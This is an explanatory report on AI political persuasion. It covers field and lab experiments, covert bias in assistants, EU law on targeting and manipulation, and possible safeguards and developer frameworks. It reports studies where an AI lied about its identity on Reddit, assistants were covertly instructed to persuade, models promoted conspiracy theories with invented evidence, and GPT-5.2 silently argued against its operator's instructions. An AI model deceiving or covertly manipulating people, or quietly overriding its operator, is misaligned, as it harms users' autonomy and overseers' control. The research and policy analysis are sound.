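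Several things may keep replies rare. Voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and Apple now filters some of them out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. People also object to campaigning by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign conversation. People found the conversation less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when the campaigner was an AI, or when the stated aim was to persuade. But describing the campaigner as an AI didn't clearly make them less willing to take part, so dislike of AI may reduce trust in a campaign more than it reduces replies.

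Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports the 1.7% reply rate and argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because adverts are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Chatbot conversations would also have been too rare for their effect to show in the results. If 1% of voters had such a conversation and a fifth of them switched sides, the gap between the parties would change by 0.4 points, far less than the polling error.

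There is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside paid surveys once it has their attention. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. But people on that forum are asking for counterarguments, and the AI lied about who it was, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor, so the result doesn't show how well honest argument would work on people who hadn't asked for it.

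### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company with a popular AI assistant doesn't have to text anyone, because people already talk to its product every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve by secretly changing the assistant's instructions. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states. People who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. After they had used the new one for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

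- The stealth group's assistant spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used an ordinary assistant.
- The single-conversation group also used an ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069), and the single conversation shifted them by 0.36. The shifts were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month.

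The four factors help explain this tenfold difference. First, 40% of the stealth group never heard the argument. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so lack of exposure roughly halved the average effect.

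After adjusting for exposure, the effect was 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of the instructions. Among those whose conversations gave the assistant an opening for it in the last day before the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14. Fading may therefore explain another halving of the effect, although people with a recent opening weren't a random group. A weaker message probably explains the remaining gap between 0.14 and 0.36. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one.

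Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time, which is some evidence against the idea that an assistant's influence builds up as users become familiar with it. But the assistant raised the subject so rarely that its influence had little chance to build up. The experiment also didn't vary personalization, so it can't show whether knowing the user helped.

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but its attempts would also be easier to detect.

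Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm opinions about basic income. Other features made it harder, since the instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers hadn't trained the models to be more persuasive. AI would have fewer opportunities to persuade people about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

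### Opinion and action

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign petitions. The study included 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking with a persuasive AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something neutral.

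The methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to use information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it (16.2 points). Helping people plan how they would act (21.2 points) and asking for small commitments first (20.6) both did better, and a mixture of all the strategies did best (23.7). People's ratings of how much they had learned were strongly correlated with changes in opinion but not with signing.

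Facts still had a large effect, at 16.2 points. In the first experiment, the information instruction produced about as many signatures as the other instructions. All eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain, so the lack of correlation between opinion and action is less striking than it sounds.

The best clue to the difference is that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already favours nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a push to sign.

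In one test in the expert study, 2,888 people each talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about something non-political, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, but here they had to persuade people by typing. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers by 6.6 points.

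Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Facts may therefore be more likely to prompt action when they concern the action itself. But the experiment didn't test Claude without those facts, so it can't show how much they contributed.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. Fading matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the first donation, just as a vote counts even if the voter later regrets it. A bigger limitation, which Linch raises, is that results for fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations.

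Nearly all the evidence that personalization adds little concerns opinions. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons such as the one between personalized and generic messages could have different results for behaviour. There was a hint of this in the stock-ranking experiment, where personal arguments led more people to change their rankings but did not clearly affect their ratings.

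### Choosing whom to talk to

Information about people can help a campaign decide who should hear an argument, even if it does little to improve the argument itself. The Wisconsin campaign texted voters it had identified as undecided, instead of paying to reach people who had made up their minds. Michael Tesler, a political scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), expects better microtargeting to help campaigns most in getting people to vote.

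The petition results suggest why. Suppose a conversation makes existing supporters 25 points more likely to sign and everyone else 10 points more likely, and that half the public are supporters. With the same argument, a campaign that can pay for 10,000 conversations would gain 1,750 signatures by choosing people at random and 2,500, or 43% more, by talking only to supporters. A campaign that wanted to change opinions would need the same data to find people who don't yet agree.

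Personal data might also help to win people's attention. In the Facebook studies described in Scientific American, psychologically tailored adverts drew 40% more clicks. A similar increase in the share of people who start and finish a conversation would raise total influence by 40%, eight times as much as a 5% gain in the persuasive effect. But the studies compared tailored adverts partly with mismatched ones, which may have exaggerated the benefit, and a click takes much less effort than a long conversation. A texting campaign could test this cheaply by sending half its voters a standard first message and the other half one about an issue they care about, then counting how many in each group finish the conversation.

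Campaign chatbots also collect such data. According to NPR, they learn what each voter wants from their representatives, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. So a chatbot that starts with no profile of a voter can help a campaign decide whom to contact next time and about what.

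## What rules on personal data and targeting can reach

Campaigns can use personal data to decide what to say and whom to say it to. Concern about both has led to laws that restrict the use of personal data, but a chatbot that makes the same argument to everyone doesn't need that data. Two European Union laws show how far such rules can reach.

### Limits on political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) governs the transparency and targeting of political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Under the regulation, political advertising includes messages on behalf of a party or candidate, and other messages designed to influence a vote or a law.

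The transparency rules apply to advertising that someone is normally paid to prepare or publish. Each advert must carry a label stating that it is political, who sponsored it, which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. A linked notice gives how much was spent and where the money came from. In the three months before an election, the only sponsors who may buy advertising services for it are EU citizens, foreign permanent residents who can vote in it, and organizations established in the EU that aren't under foreign control.

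The targeting rules apply to online political adverts. They define targeting as using personal data to address an advert "only to a specific person or group of persons", or to exclude people from seeing it. Under Article 18, this is legal only on three conditions:

1. The organization using the data collected it from the person concerned.
2. That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
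3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health.

The same conditions apply when a platform's software uses personal data to decide who sees an advert. Targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age is illegal even with consent. Using Cambridge Analytica's data on the Facebook friends of app users would have broken the first two conditions, because those friends neither supplied the data nor agreed to its use.

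The largest platforms, Meta and Google, responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta stopped on 6 October 2025 and, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. A law that restricts targeting has therefore led these platforms to drop untargeted political adverts as well.

Enforcement is still patchy. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms to enforce political advertising rules during Hungary's April 2026 election. The EU's public repository of online political adverts opened on 12 October 2026, but only as a voluntary pilot (The Brussels Times, *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, 2026).

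### Manipulation and vulnerability in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. The wording used here comes from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
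- These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Its conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm are similar to those in the manipulation ban. Neither ban mentions personal data. The manipulation ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and the vulnerability ban covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a whole group, so both could in principle apply to an argument that is identical for everyone.

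In practice, the conditions are hard to meet. The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". The guidelines suggest that complying with data protection law should reduce the risk of manipulation. That makes sense for a chatbot that exploits private information, but a chatbot that holds no personal data can easily comply even if its arguments are misleading.

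The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and became enforceable that August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Forum also reported that about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Nobody therefore knows how strictly regulators will interpret the conditions.

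Another part of the Act fits generic persuasion better because it doesn't depend on personal data. It classifies as high-risk any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or people's voting behaviour. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign's logistics. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must document, among other things, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and the arrangements for human oversight.

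These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards developers need were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

### A chatbot that knows nothing about its users

Suppose a party in an EU country builds a chatbot to support its candidate, Marta Lind. The chatbot has no profiles, user accounts or memory. It gives everyone the same 30 claims about Lind's record, eight of them false. The table shows which rules would apply if the party put the chatbot on its own website, paid a news site to show it to every reader, or paid the site to show it only to readers selected using personal data.

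| Rule | Party's own website | Paid advert for every reader | Paid advert for selected readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming the sponsor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of spending and funding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consent to use of personal data | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on profiling with sensitive data | No | No | Yes |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, unless obvious |
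| AI Act's manipulation ban | Probably not met | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| High-risk duties | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | From December 2027 |

Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Authorities began enforcing this and other transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

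The party's own website needs no label because the transparency rules cover paid services but not what the regulation calls "in-house activities". This matters little if the website carries the party's name, but more if an AI company secretly tells its popular assistant to argue for Lind, much as the assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues argued about basic income. On the regulation's wording, this would also be an in-house activity and wouldn't need a label. The targeting rules do cover in-house activities, so the company would need consent if it used personal data to choose which users to approach. It wouldn't need consent if it approached everyone without using such data.

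None of the duties in the table would make the party remove the eight false claims. The political advertising regulation leaves the content of adverts to other laws, which may include national rules on defamation or election falsehoods. Of the EU rules described here, the manipulation ban is the most likely to apply, especially if the party knew the claims were false. But a regulator would have to show that the claims changed people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm, and it isn't clear that voting for a different candidate counts as such harm. If all 30 claims were true but one-sided, the case would be even weaker.

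Most real chatbots also respond to what people type. If a voter mentions that she is a nurse and the chatbot switches to Lind's record on hospitals, it is using personal information to change its message. Whether this counts as targeting is uncertain. The European Union regulation's definition of targeting concerns who receives an advert, and the chatbot was open to everyone. But each reply could be treated as a separate advert addressed to one person. The regulation doesn't settle the question, because it defines an advert only as "an instance of political advertising". If replies do count, the rules could be very strict, because people who discuss politics usually reveal their political opinions, and profiling based on those is illegal in political advertising even with consent.

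### Reasons other than persuasion

Limits on targeting can be justified even if personalized messages aren't especially persuasive. One of the regulation's two stated objectives is to protect fundamental rights, in particular privacy. The people whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained had grounds for complaint even if the company changed no votes.

Limits on targeting also make it harder to promise different things to different people. Lind could tell commuters that she will build a tram line and tell drivers that she won't. Each message might be no more persuasive than a good generic argument, but she can't keep both promises. Voters can more easily hold a candidate to her word if she has to say the same thing to everyone. The regulation's preamble gives a related reason for limiting targeting, which is that it leads to "fragmentation of the public debate".

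A message sent to everyone is also easier to check. Journalists and opponents could examine Lind's 30 claims once and publish the eight errors for everybody. If a campaign sends 500 different messages to 500 groups, a false claim may reach only people who are unlikely to question it. In its *Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance* (2025), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe argued that transparency is vital for people to recognize political adverts and understand where they come from. But a label and a notice of spending don't reveal what a chatbot told each voter. Finding that out would require records of its conversations, which raises a privacy problem.

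Finally, targeting can help a persuader find people who are easy to harm. A misleading loan offer does more damage if the lender shows it only to people searching for help with debt, even if the wording isn't adapted to them. The regulation's preamble mentions the danger that political campaigns could time and place adverts to exploit people's vulnerabilities. Outside politics, the AI Act's vulnerability ban might apply to the lender if it used AI, since serious debt is plausibly a "specific social or economic situation".

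### What an average can hide

The average gain from personalization in the British study, 0.43 points, could also reflect large effects on a few people. The average would be the same if personalization moved everyone 0.43 points further, or if it moved one person in a hundred 43 points further and no one else at all. If the people it moved were those in distress, the case for protection would be strong despite the small average.

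Researchers could partly test this by comparing the spread of opinions after personalized and generic messages. If personalization moved everyone by the same amount, the spread wouldn't change. If it moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else, a standard deviation of 20 points would rise to about 20.5, and an experiment with tens of thousands of people could detect that difference. There is no particular reason to think the British study included such a group. But its conversations were about public policy, so it couldn't show what happens when a persuader with something to sell knows that somebody is ill, lonely or in debt.

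### Has microtargeting been a distraction?

If the aim is to limit how much AI changes people's minds, there is a strong case for focusing less on personal data. In the British study, ending personalization completely would have reduced the average effect only about as much as making the generic part of the argument 5% less persuasive. Yet the EU regulation sets detailed conditions on the use of data and none on the accuracy of an advert's claims, and the high-risk rules that would cover Lind's chatbot are a year away.

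Work on targeting may not have caused the neglect. The high-risk rules were delayed partly because standards were missing. Lawmakers also have good reasons to avoid judging political arguments, because a rule against persuasive claims would restrict free speech far more directly than a rule about consent to use data.

There is better evidence that restricting targeting did some harm. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the EU should have kept mainly to transparency and checks on advertisers' identities. It thinks the platforms would probably have kept running political adverts under a narrower law. Instead, paid adverts with identifiable sponsors largely disappeared, while influencers and emotionally charged posts remained. Before Germany's 2025 federal election, the far-right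 AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Centrist parties therefore lost more advertising than the AfD did.

Who Targets Me adds that this probably helped shape the September 2026 election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures can't establish that, since they don't show how many votes the adverts would have won. But the loss of transparency is harmful regardless of its effect on the vote. A campaign that can't buy labelled adverts may instead use a chatbot on its own website, which doesn't need a label.

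The size of an effect is therefore not enough to decide where safeguards should go. Much of the effect of generic argument comes from accurate claims, which people may be glad to have heard. A smaller effect can deserve more attention if it does more harm per person, or if a rule can prevent it without restricting legitimate speech. Data limits largely meet the second condition, although the platforms' departure shows that they have drawbacks. They are worth having for privacy, public scrutiny and the protection of vulnerable people, but they are a poor defence against AI persuasion in general.

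### Assistants with memory and access to accounts

Data limits may become more important as assistants remember more and gain access to people's email, calendars and bank accounts. Such an assistant could know that someone's rent is overdue, that they are getting divorced and that they tend to shop late at night. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) warns that online advertising's existing conflicts with privacy and user safety could worsen as the industry uses more AI.

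The claim that richer data will make AI much more persuasive is still mostly a prediction. Still, the stock-ranking experiment gives some reason to expect personal facts to matter more in people's decisions about their own lives. The EU's political advertising regulation doesn't apply to most of those decisions. An assistant that uses someone's overdue bills to sell them an expensive loan would come under general data protection and consumer law, and perhaps the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

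Banning memory would also remove much of what makes an assistant useful, since bank data that could help sell someone a bad loan could also help them avoid one. A narrower rule could build on Article 18's separate consent for political advertising. An assistant could use stored information to do what its user asked, but would need separate permission to use it to promote a product, candidate or cause on someone else's behalf. This rule would not affect Lind's chatbot, but it would limit persuasion by assistants that hold far more information about people than any campaign in the experiments had.

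## Safeguards aimed at the argument

Rules on personal data would not stop Marta Lind's chatbot from giving every voter the same 30 claims, including the eight false ones. Other safeguards act on the claims, the model that writes them or the people who read them. The last column of the table covers the case where the party runs its own copy of a model and can change it freely.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Main cost | Main weakness | Works if the operator controls the model? |
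|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy instructions | False claims | Someone has to decide what is true | One-sided arguments from true claims | No |
| Refusals | Whole positions, such as conspiracy theories | May block legitimate arguments | Developers apply them unevenly | No |
| Corrections | False beliefs, after the conversation | Someone has to find the people affected | Few people would get one | Yes |
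| Limits on length and speed | Number of claims | Less information for everyone | Don't limit the number of conversations | No |
| Tests before release | Whatever the test measures | Time and thousands of participants | Miss later changes to the model | No |
| Labels and warnings | Trust in the source | May reduce trust in accurate messages | People are persuaded anyway | Only if the operator obeys the law |
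| Aids to the listener | Ability to judge the claims | Effort | Few people use them | Yes |

### Accuracy instructions

The best evidence on accuracy instructions comes from the third conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, with 818 people. They stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for the theories, it then raised belief by about 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points in the previous experiment. When it argued against them, it still lowered belief by about 11 points, so the instruction did little to reduce the model's persuasiveness when it was arguing for the truth.

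The instruction worked in two ways. First, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Second, when it did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore seem to account for slightly more than half of the total reduction, and failures to argue the assigned side for the rest. This split is rough because the model presumably abandoned the theories with the least evidence.

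The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, and participants in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. The age difference probably matters little, since age did not predict how much people changed their views.

The main weakness is that a model can still mislead people with true claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the accuracy-only model raised belief in the theories by 5.1 points.

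In ordinary politics, the instruction would reduce persuasion even less. Suppose it removed the eight false claims from Lind's chatbot. In the expert study, each halving of the number of claims lowered persuasion by about 2.6 points, so going from 30 claims to 22 would lower it by about 1.2 points. The party could avoid even that loss by adding eight true claims. Voters would get better information, but the chatbot would be nearly as persuasive as before.

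A stricter rule could require the chatbot to include the strongest evidence against its position. If the chatbot said a tram line in another city had cut traffic by a tenth, it would have to add that the traffic came back in the second year. But someone would have to decide which omissions matter, and political campaigns have always left out inconvenient facts. The rule would be easier to justify for a general-purpose assistant, which people expect to be impartial, than for a chatbot branded by a party.

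### Refusals

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly avoided promoting conspiracy theories, even without an instruction to be accurate. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told it to argue for the theories and allowed it to invent evidence. It argued for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and declined in 15.6%. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points (95% interval 10.6 to 17.4) among the people it was told to convince.

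A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, but not all developers build their models to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had promoted the theories as readily with its standard safeguards as without them.

Most of the time, GPT-5.2 went beyond refusing and argued for the opposite of what its operator had asked. That was welcome here because nearly all the theories were false. But on a disputed policy, a model that quietly switched sides would be persuading people of its developer's view, or its own.

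Refusals suit claims that are clearly false and harmful, but not most political persuasion, because a campaign or charity may have good reasons to want help making its case. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will support. If a model produced arguments for a tram line but not against it, that refusal could influence opinion more than any personalized message.

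### Corrections

Costello and colleagues also tested whether people could recover from being misled. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim.

The correction lowered belief by roughly 15 to 19 points in the first two experiments, more than the first chatbot had raised it, so people ended up 5.8 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 3.2 points below it in the second. In the fourth experiment, correcting people who had heard the case against a theory left the effect of that case intact. A correction can therefore reduce false beliefs without simply reversing whatever the previous speaker argued.

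These conditions were nearly ideal, because the correction came immediately and from a chatbot that had exact information about what the person had heard and why. Outside an experiment, a persuader has no reason to share its transcripts, and many people would never find out that they had been misled. The design also combined a warning with a rebuttal, so it can't separate their effects. Corrections would probably work less well against misleading arguments made of true claims, because they contain no false claim to rebut.

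A law could require campaigns to keep records of what their chatbots told people and to send corrections when a claim proved false. Corrections would be more practical for Lind's chatbot because its eight errors are the same for everyone. But the campaign would also need a way to contact its users, which conflicts with the privacy advantage of holding no personal data.

### Limits on volume and speed

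Limiting how much or how fast a chatbot can write reduces the number of claims it can make. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a debater's speed and message length, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%. This drop is roughly ten times the average gain from personalization in the British study, so volume is a more promising target than personal data if the only aim is to reduce persuasion.

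The limit would still have to be severe to remove most of the effect. If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by 2.6 points, cutting it from 14 points to 7 would require going from 37 claims per conversation to about six. The slowed AI, with about 12 claims, was still roughly twice as persuasive as ordinary people, and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

These safeguards would make AI less useful to everyone who wants information. People felt they had learned less from the slowed AI. GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation when it argued against conspiracy theories under its standard and accuracy-only instructions, and a strict word limit would probably weaken those arguments too. A 90-second wait before every reply would also make a chatbot tiresome to use for work unrelated to persuasion.

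Hackenburg and colleagues note that a rapid stream of claims could overwhelm people and make it harder to see what matters most. To make it harder for a persuader to overwhelm users this way, an assistant could answer political questions briefly by default and offer more detail on request.

Slowing AI to reduce its persuasiveness also conflicts with efforts to make it recognizable as AI. People rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the normal one, so a rule requiring the change might make AI easier to mistake for a person. Any such rule would need to be paired with a clear label and limited to a narrow category, such as chatbots that campaign for a party, because regulators can't easily say when an ordinary answer becomes persuasion.

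### What a test should measure

A developer could test how far a new model shifts opinions before releasing it. That single figure would show whether there was a problem but not which safeguard might help. A more useful test would have four parts:

- **A generic baseline.** Some participants talk to the model when it has information about them, and others when it doesn't. Without the second group, the developer can't tell whether removing personal data would make the model less persuasive.
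- **A claim count.** If a new version is more persuasive and also makes three times as many claims, a limit on length may help. If the number of claims hasn't changed, the cause probably lies elsewhere.
- **An accuracy score.** Two models may persuade equally well, one with 95% accurate claims and the other with 60%. The test should also check for important omissions.
- **A measure of decisions.** Participants should have to do something, such as sign a petition or divide a real bonus, because a change of opinion is a poor guide to action.

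The two versions of GPT-4o in the British study show why the claim count and the accuracy score matter. The newer version was more persuasive, but it also made far more claims and was less accurate, which a developer that measured only persuasion would have missed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. Two groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. In one group the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. Everyone then rated their beliefs and faced two decisions, one involving money.

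The monetary decision is a strength of the design. But the control group also read a one-sided case, presented on cards, so the results measure how much a conversation adds to static information, not the full effect of the argument. A highly persuasive model could still score low if the cards were persuasive too.

The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts and found that using more of them didn't consistently predict success. That fits the evidence that much of the persuasion comes from factual claims, although the study doesn't establish it. Results in one area also didn't predict results in another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health. A developer that tested its model only on political opinions could therefore misjudge its influence on financial decisions.

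Good tests of persuasiveness are expensive because detecting a 2-point difference between two versions could take over 3,000 participants. A large company may be able to afford that when it launches a major model, but not for every small update, even though a small update can change persuasiveness a lot.

### What developers' frameworks cover

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and what they will do if they find them. The three largest American companies with such frameworks treat persuasion differently.

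OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The framework concentrates on capabilities in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's July 2026 models in those three areas. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. These measures could stop a campaign from using OpenAI's models openly, but they don't commit the company to measuring how persuasive each new model is.

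Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. That matters for persuasion because extra training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

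Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm as a result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would need to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

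Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and automated research. It mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do to its users. Anthropic says that harmful manipulation is assessed under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's AI safety law and other regulations.

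A chatbot that changes votes by listing facts might not count as manipulative under this approach. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, like Simon, distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which they regard as more benign. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that people can examine the evidence, and participants in the expert study were bad at spotting false claims. Their definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, so it would cover false evidence. But to apply it to a fact-filled argument, a developer would have to check the facts as well as look for manipulative tactics.

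### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian group that counters misinformation, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other false claims, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, cites the same research and says the supposed human was presented as an expert. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

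This makes sense if people respond mainly to the claims. A passenger forecast for a tram line is equally good evidence for the line whether it came from an AI or a human. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants knew they were talking to an AI and were told in the consent form that information in the study might not be accurate. The chatbots still changed their beliefs substantially. But the researchers didn't test a version without the warning, so the warning may have reduced the effect somewhat.

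A warning about the persuader's aim may work better than one about its identity. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite older research in which telling people that a message was meant to persuade them made it less effective. In their own survey, people in Britain were less willing to take part in a conversation when its stated aim was to persuade, but stating this aim had no clear effect in the United States. But when Carrella and colleagues warned people that political ads were tailored to their personalities, the tailored ads were still more persuasive.

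Labels can also reduce trust in accurate messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought less of an organization that used AI for political outreach, even when the aim was only to inform. A health agency that honestly labelled its vaccine chatbot could lose trust in the same way, while a dishonest operator would avoid that loss by leaving out the label.

A more useful label on Lind's chatbot might read, "This chatbot supports Marta Lind and leaves out evidence against her." To test it, researchers could show it to a random half of the chatbot's users. With about 1,000 people in each half, they could reliably detect whether the label reduced a 10-point effect by a quarter. Even if the label didn't work, people would have a right to know whom the chatbot supports.

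### Aids to the listener

Another approach is to help people judge the argument for themselves. The simplest way is to present the other side, for example by letting voters talk to an AI that opposes Lind after they talk to the one that supports her. This could work well for policy disputes where both sides have good evidence, but it is less suitable when one side is wrong. GPT-4o moved people about as far toward conspiracy theories as away from them, so hearing both cases might leave people roughly where they started. The correction by Costello and colleagues did better because it addressed specific false claims instead of automatically taking the opposite side.

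Source checking can help, but few people do it, as the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues showed. A second AI could check claims automatically and mark those it couldn't confirm, but it would have to run independently of the persuader and would sometimes be wrong. It would also miss misleading omissions unless its designers instructed it to look for them.

Some people may need more help than others. Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate how much each person's belief depended on which side the chatbot argued. The estimated difference averaged 39.1 points in the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to move. Political views made no clear difference. The study can't show whether experience with AI makes people more careful, because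 frequent users may differ in other ways.

Knowing about the subject may also help a little. In the expert study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Teaching people about an issue before a campaign reaches them might therefore reduce AI's advantage, but most of that advantage would remain.

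Less evidence supports prompts that ask people to stop and think. The slowed AI gave people more time to form objections, but it also made fewer claims, so its weaker effect doesn't show that reflection helps. An experiment could keep the long messages and ask half of the participants to write down their best objection before each reply. If that made the AI less persuasive, an assistant could offer a similar prompt before an important decision, though this would make it slower to use.

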